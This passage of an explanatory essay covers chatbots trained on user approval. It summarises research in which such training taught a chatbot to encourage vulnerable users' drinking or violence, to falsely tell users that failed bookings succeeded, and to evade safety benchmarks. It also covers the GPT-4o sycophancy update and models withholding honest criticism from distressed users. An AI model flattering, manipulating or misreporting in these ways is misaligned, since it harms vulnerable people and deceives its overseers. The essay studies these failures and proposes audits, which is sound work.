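A planning model could probably explain its forecast in terms of Mara's interests, but such explanations are easy to produce. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had a chatbot write private reasoning before replying to simulated users. Training on approval had taught it to encourage some users' harmful habits, and its reasoning almost always justified this as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is poor evidence of the chatbot's motives. The finding is also a reason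 not to rely on a model's account of what Mara would want.

### Approval as a target

Training on approval seems to let users set the target themselves, but people don't always approve of what helps them. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports an experiment that Hall and Hart published in October 2026. In it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. People liked a chatbot that affirmed their views more than one that challenged them, and were more eager to use it again. However, those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The third chatbot was a popular model with no special instructions, and its effects were close to those of the affirming one.

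Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot is trained to win simulated users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users and another model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. Training then reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth.

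When every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win their approval, the chatbot learned such tactics within a few rounds. In a therapy setting, it encouraged users who wanted to drink, steal or become violent. In another setting, where its ticket-booking tool kept failing, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.

In the most important experiment, only some therapy users were gameable. Their background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users' notes described independent people. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating the rest appropriately. Williams and colleagues got similar results without telling the model who was gullible.

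Common safety checks missed this. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model did no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more, but in the booking setting, the filter led the chatbot to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them.

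These experiments show that approval training can teach a chatbot to target vulnerable people, but not how often real products do so. The users and their ratings were simulated, and some of the situations were unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Still, only a small minority of users need to reward bad advice for a chatbot to learn this, and Mara might do so on a bad night.

### The GPT-4o update and what followed

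A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

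The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

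The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' preferences between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed people millions of times a day. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on such preferences improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning.

GPT-4o shows how training on a proxy can change how a system treats people's feelings without anyone choosing the change. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody there decided that users should feel flattered or angry. GPT-4o had no target for their emotions, so this wasn't emotional steering in the strict sense. OpenAI could reverse the change within days only because it was watching for problems and had kept the old version.

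OpenAI says it has since changed what it measures. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. It also says OpenAI looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are probably a better proxy than one thumbs-up, but they could still mislead, because Kirk and colleagues found that some people came to want a chatbot more while liking it less.

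Testing has also improved. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%, and introduced tests for emotional reliance. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included mental health tests with adversarial simulated users and a test of whether models avoid deceiving people. Sycophancy may also be fairly easy to reduce. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

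OpenAI is now more likely to catch a repeat of April 2025, but the underlying problem remains. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) judges that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is very good at doing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression and isn't about emotions, but it suggests that developers who replace users' ratings with a machine's have swapped one proxy for another. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who says the company will prioritise making upcoming models nicer to work with. OpenAI will need some way to measure that, and users' ratings are the obvious choice.

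### When the system knows how the user feels

A chatbot can also treat people differently because of their feelings without having a target for those feelings. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly in a conflict, and 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions. Each model first commented on a post as if a third party had written it, then responded to the same post sent as the user's own message, and the study compared the two verdicts.

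When the models had judged someone's behaviour to be wrong, they often withheld that judgment from the person. The rate ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. Changes in the other direction were much rarer.

The researchers then added a note about how the user had been feeling lately. On average, notes about loneliness raised the rate of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points, and notes about distress raised it by 10.3. Notes about joy raised it by 7.8 points, so part of the effect may come from mentioning any feeling. Claude's rate changed little when the note was in its background instructions, but rose by 16 points when a user told it directly about being distressed.

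When the user felt bad, the models seldom switched from disagreeing with an unpopular opinion to agreeing with it, and more often avoided taking a position. Where GPT-4o had originally disagreed, a note about distress made it 57.9 points more likely to give a non-committal answer, though this figure comes from only about 38 posts.

Holding back isn't always wrong. A kind friend might wait until morning to tell someone they had behaved badly. But if Mara asks whether her loan looks all right, she needs to hear tonight that the rate triples, and a chatbot that became vague because she seemed anxious would let her down. Li and colleagues studied single replies from models released in 2024 and 2025, so longer conversations and newer models may differ. Their results still suggest that a company could truthfully say it had no target for Mara's mood while its chatbot gave her less honest answers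 because of that mood.

### NeMo: choosing between comfort and understanding

Developers can reward a chatbot for more than making people feel better. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, describe a training method called NeMo, which rewards emotional relief and "cognitive growth" together. Cognitive growth is roughly progress in understanding a problem and becoming ready to act on it. NeMo simulates a short stretch of conversation after each possible reply and measures how far the simulated user improves on both. If both change in the same direction, the reward is:

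emotional weight × emotional change + cognitive weight × cognitive change

The two weights add up to 1 and depend on the user's arousal. The weight on cognitive growth follows an upside-down U curve that peaks at moderate arousal, on the theory that people who are very agitated or very flat are less open to guidance. Each simulated user has their own curve.

Suppose Mara's arousal is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In this invented example, a soothing reply would give her 10 points of relief and 2 of understanding, and an explanation would give her 2 of relief and 10 of understanding. The table compares two curves of the kind NeMo uses:

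| Curve | Cognitive weight at 0.9 | Reward for soothing | Reward for explaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beta(2, 2), which peaks at 0.5 | 0.36 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Beta(4, 2), which peaks at 0.75 | 0.69 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Mara and the two replies are the same in both rows. The better reply changes only because someone picked a different curve.

If one measure improves and the other gets worse, NeMo gives them equal weight. A large enough improvement in one can still compensate for harm to the other, although Bo and colleagues intend the equal weighting to prevent this. Suppose explaining the tripling rate lowers Mara's relief by 10 points and raises her understanding by 16. The explanation would score 3 points, so the soothing reply would score higher on either curve.

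In tests with simulated users, NeMo scored 88.9 for emotion and 69.3 for cognition. The strongest earlier method, which rewards only emotion, scored 74.0 and 59.8, and a version of NeMo that always weighted the two goals equally scored 83.9 and 65.1. Rewarding understanding as well as emotion needn't make a chatbot less comforting, at least with these simulated users. Training for emotion alone made the chatbot good at empathy but weaker at skills related to understanding. The simulator that produced the main scores also supplied the training rewards, although four human judges preferred NeMo's conversations on most dimensions too.

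When the designers chose the measures and the curves, they made a value judgment about how much Mara's understanding is worth compared with her comfort. None of these results can show whether that judgment is right. Mara might judge differently, and her lender almost certainly would.

### What an outside auditor would need

A promise that an app is meant to help people feel better reveals little about rewards and weights like these. Stahl and colleagues suggest laws that require organisations to share data about their systems, a regulator with the power to grant access to them, and published impact assessments. They also want critical groups such as Privacy International to be able to examine AI systems. To check emotional steering, an auditor would need at least these records:

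- The target state, who or what chose it, the reasons for it, and who can overrule it. If a model chose it, the auditor would also need the model's instructions.
- Every reward signal and its weight, with a history of changes. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o suggests that several changes can cause a problem together even if each looks harmless alone.
- The situations used in training, with the model's replies to them. Williams and colleagues warn that tests on other situations can miss behaviour a model has learned to show only to certain users. At present, only the company that trained the model can run this check.
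- Measured effects on people's decisions as well as their moods, with separate results for vulnerable users. Mara's lender should know how many borrowers read the terms and how many later missed payments, with and without the music.
- Objections from the company's own testers, and what managers did about them.

Spot checks can miss harm to a small group. If a chatbot mistreats 2% of its users, an auditor who reads conversations with 50 random users has a 36% chance of finding no mistreatment (0.98^50). The auditor would need to sample about 150 users to bring that chance below 5%. Auditors would do better to seek out vulnerable users or simulate them.

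Invented users could also help an auditor discover a target that a company hasn't admitted to. The auditor could give Mara's app two borrowers with identical pulse readings and messages, one with a loan to sign tonight and one without. If the app played soothing music only for the first, the auditor would have good reason to ask what the lender was trying to achieve. The test would also spare Mara from having a stranger read a record of her moods.
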